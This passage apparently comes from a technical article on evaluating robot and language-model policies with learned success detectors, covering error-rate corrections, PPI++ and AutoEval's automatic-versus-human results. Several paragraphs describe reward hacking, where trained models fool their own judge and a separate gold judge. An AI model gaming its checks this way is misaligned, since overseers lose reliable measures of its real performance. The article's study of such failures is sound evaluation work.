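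Sahu and Pandey acknowledge this problem in their own work. They used their detector to choose the test screenshots, supply the training actions and define the right answer, so they base any broader claim on the websites' databases. Testing a detector's accuracy before training gives little protection, because training changes which failures are common. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, notes that researchers rarely report both a detector's agreement with people and the improvement in the policy it trains.

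There are still good reasons to share a detector, including cost. Sun and colleagues found that the few models accurate enough to trust, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training and evaluation require. Their own fine-tuned detectors came closest to those models and cost 30 to 60 times less. Chen puts RoboJev's computing cost at about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video processing and serving. Once a team has paid to train such a model, using it for another purpose costs very little.

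Sharing a detector also keeps the definition of success consistent. If the reward requires a closed jar and the stopping check accepts a lid resting on top, the agent will stop before it finishes what it learned to do. A team with one detector can also use the mistakes it finds during evaluation to improve the reward and the stopping check.

Most of these benefits remain if stopping and reward use the same model with separate thresholds and evaluation uses a different method. I would be more cautious about irreversible actions.

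 If a policy has learned to trigger the detector's errors, a payment check that uses the same detector offers no protection against them.

A second learned detector isn't always independent of the first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, language models trained against one judge also fooled the separate "gold" judge used as the reference, reaching an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. A second VLM given the same camera view of the robot could easily make the same mistakes as the first. A force sensor, a shop's order database or a person standing at the bench provides different evidence.

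An outside measure can reveal the problem during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a language model trained with a weak judge on medical questions scored highest on an external benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the benchmark score kept improving.

### Correcting a measured success rate

An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them, as in the earlier estimates of Fara-7B's success rate. In the notation of the expected-reward formula, where q is now the share of attempts that the detector passes, the correction is

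p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a detector passes 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones, and passes 45% of an agent's attempts overall. The agent's true success rate, p, is then (0.45 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.36. The detector's pass rate overestimates the success rate of agents that succeed less than two-thirds of the time and underestimates that of better agents. It also shrinks differences, so an improvement from 30% to 40% appears as one from 41% to 48%.

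Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge text. People label a small calibration set to estimate t and f, and the judge labels everything else. The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in t and f as well as in q.

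That uncertainty can be large. Suppose in the example that q comes from 1,000 attempts, and t and f come from 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures. The formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of about 12 percentage points. If people had instead labelled 100 random attempts by the agent and ignored the detector, the margin would have been about 9 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures has to get about 85% of each right, and at that accuracy the correction helps only for agents that succeed about half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition. Reusing one calibration set for many agents would make the correction more attractive, but t and f would have to be the same for all of them.

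### When the error rates come from another policy

In the previous section's example, the detector passes 45% of policy B's attempts, although only 10% succeed. If an evaluator measured f on policy A's obvious failures, where it is 5%, the formula would give B a success rate of 47%. B would then appear far better than A, whose true success rate is 30%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example with text models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a t − f of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Because the formula divides by t − f, a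 small value magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and each model's actual ones.

The safer method is to label a random sample of the new agent's own attempts. Fiedler gets the most reliable results from PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted labels with many model predictions:

p ≈ (human success rate in the sample) + λ × (pass rate on all attempts − pass rate in the sample)

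Suppose the detector passes 45% of 1,000 attempts. People label a random sample of 100 and find 38 successes, while the detector passes 48 of the same 100. The sample apparently contains slightly too many attempts that look successful, so the estimate should be a little below 38%. The weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance, is about 0.65 with the error rates above, so the estimate is 0.38 + 0.65 × (0.45 − 0.48), or about 0.36. The margin of error falls from about 9 points to 7.

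With a poor detector, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. For policy B, λ would be about 0.18, and the detector's verdicts would narrow the margin by only about 5%. In Fiedler's biology test, where the judge was poor, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 14.9 points.

The labels should come from people who have better evidence than the detector and haven't read its reasoning. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the same statistics to a simulator instead of a detector, using a few paired real trials to correct many simulated ones.

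### AutoEval: comparing automatic and human results

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) is a system that tests robot policies around the clock. A policy attempts a task, a classifier labels the final image as success or failure, and a second policy resets the scene for the next attempt. In one 24-hour run, the system completed about 850 attempts and needed human help three times.

The classifiers are PaliGemma models, each fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled images of one scene. Zhou and colleagues use a classifier only if its accuracy exceeds 95%. Otherwise, they collect images it misjudged and retrain it.

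The table compares the automatic results with human evaluation for six policies on five tasks. Each cell gives successes out of 50, with the automatic count first and the human count second.

| Policy | Open drawer | Close drawer | Eggplant to basket | Eggplant to sink | Fold cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 40 / 40 | 46 / 46 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 12 |
| Open π₀ | 29 / 24 | 46 / 45 | 7 / 7 | 47 / 47 | 12 / 3 |
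| Octo | 1 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SuSIE | 1 / 2 | 18 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 10 |
| MiniVLA | 33 / 32 | 49 / 49 | 38 / 38 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 8 |

Overall, the success rate was 27.2% under automatic evaluation and 25.3% under human evaluation. The average correlation between the two was 0.942. To measure how badly the automatic results misranked policies, Zhou and colleagues used the success-rate gap between policies ranked in the wrong order. Each policy's largest such gap averaged 1.5 percentage points.

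The counts for cloth folding imply a correlation of about 0.72, which is below the average. The system gave Open π₀ 12 successes instead of 3, which moved it from fourth place to second. The perfect correlation on the sink task is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only one policy ever succeeded. So many of the other counts match exactly that people may have scored the same attempts as the classifier, although the paper describes 50 attempts for each method. If they did, the comparison tests the classifier but not the effect of automatic resets.

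These conditions are favourable for a detector because the camera, lighting and objects stay fixed, and the six policies are public models that weren't trained on the classifier's outputs. If a policy were trained on those outputs, the classifier would need to be compared with human labels again on that policy's attempts.

Resets can cause errors too. Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 50 attempts to put the eggplant in the sink and found three false successes linked to failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink when the next attempt begins, a classifier that sees only the final image will record a success even if the robot does nothing.
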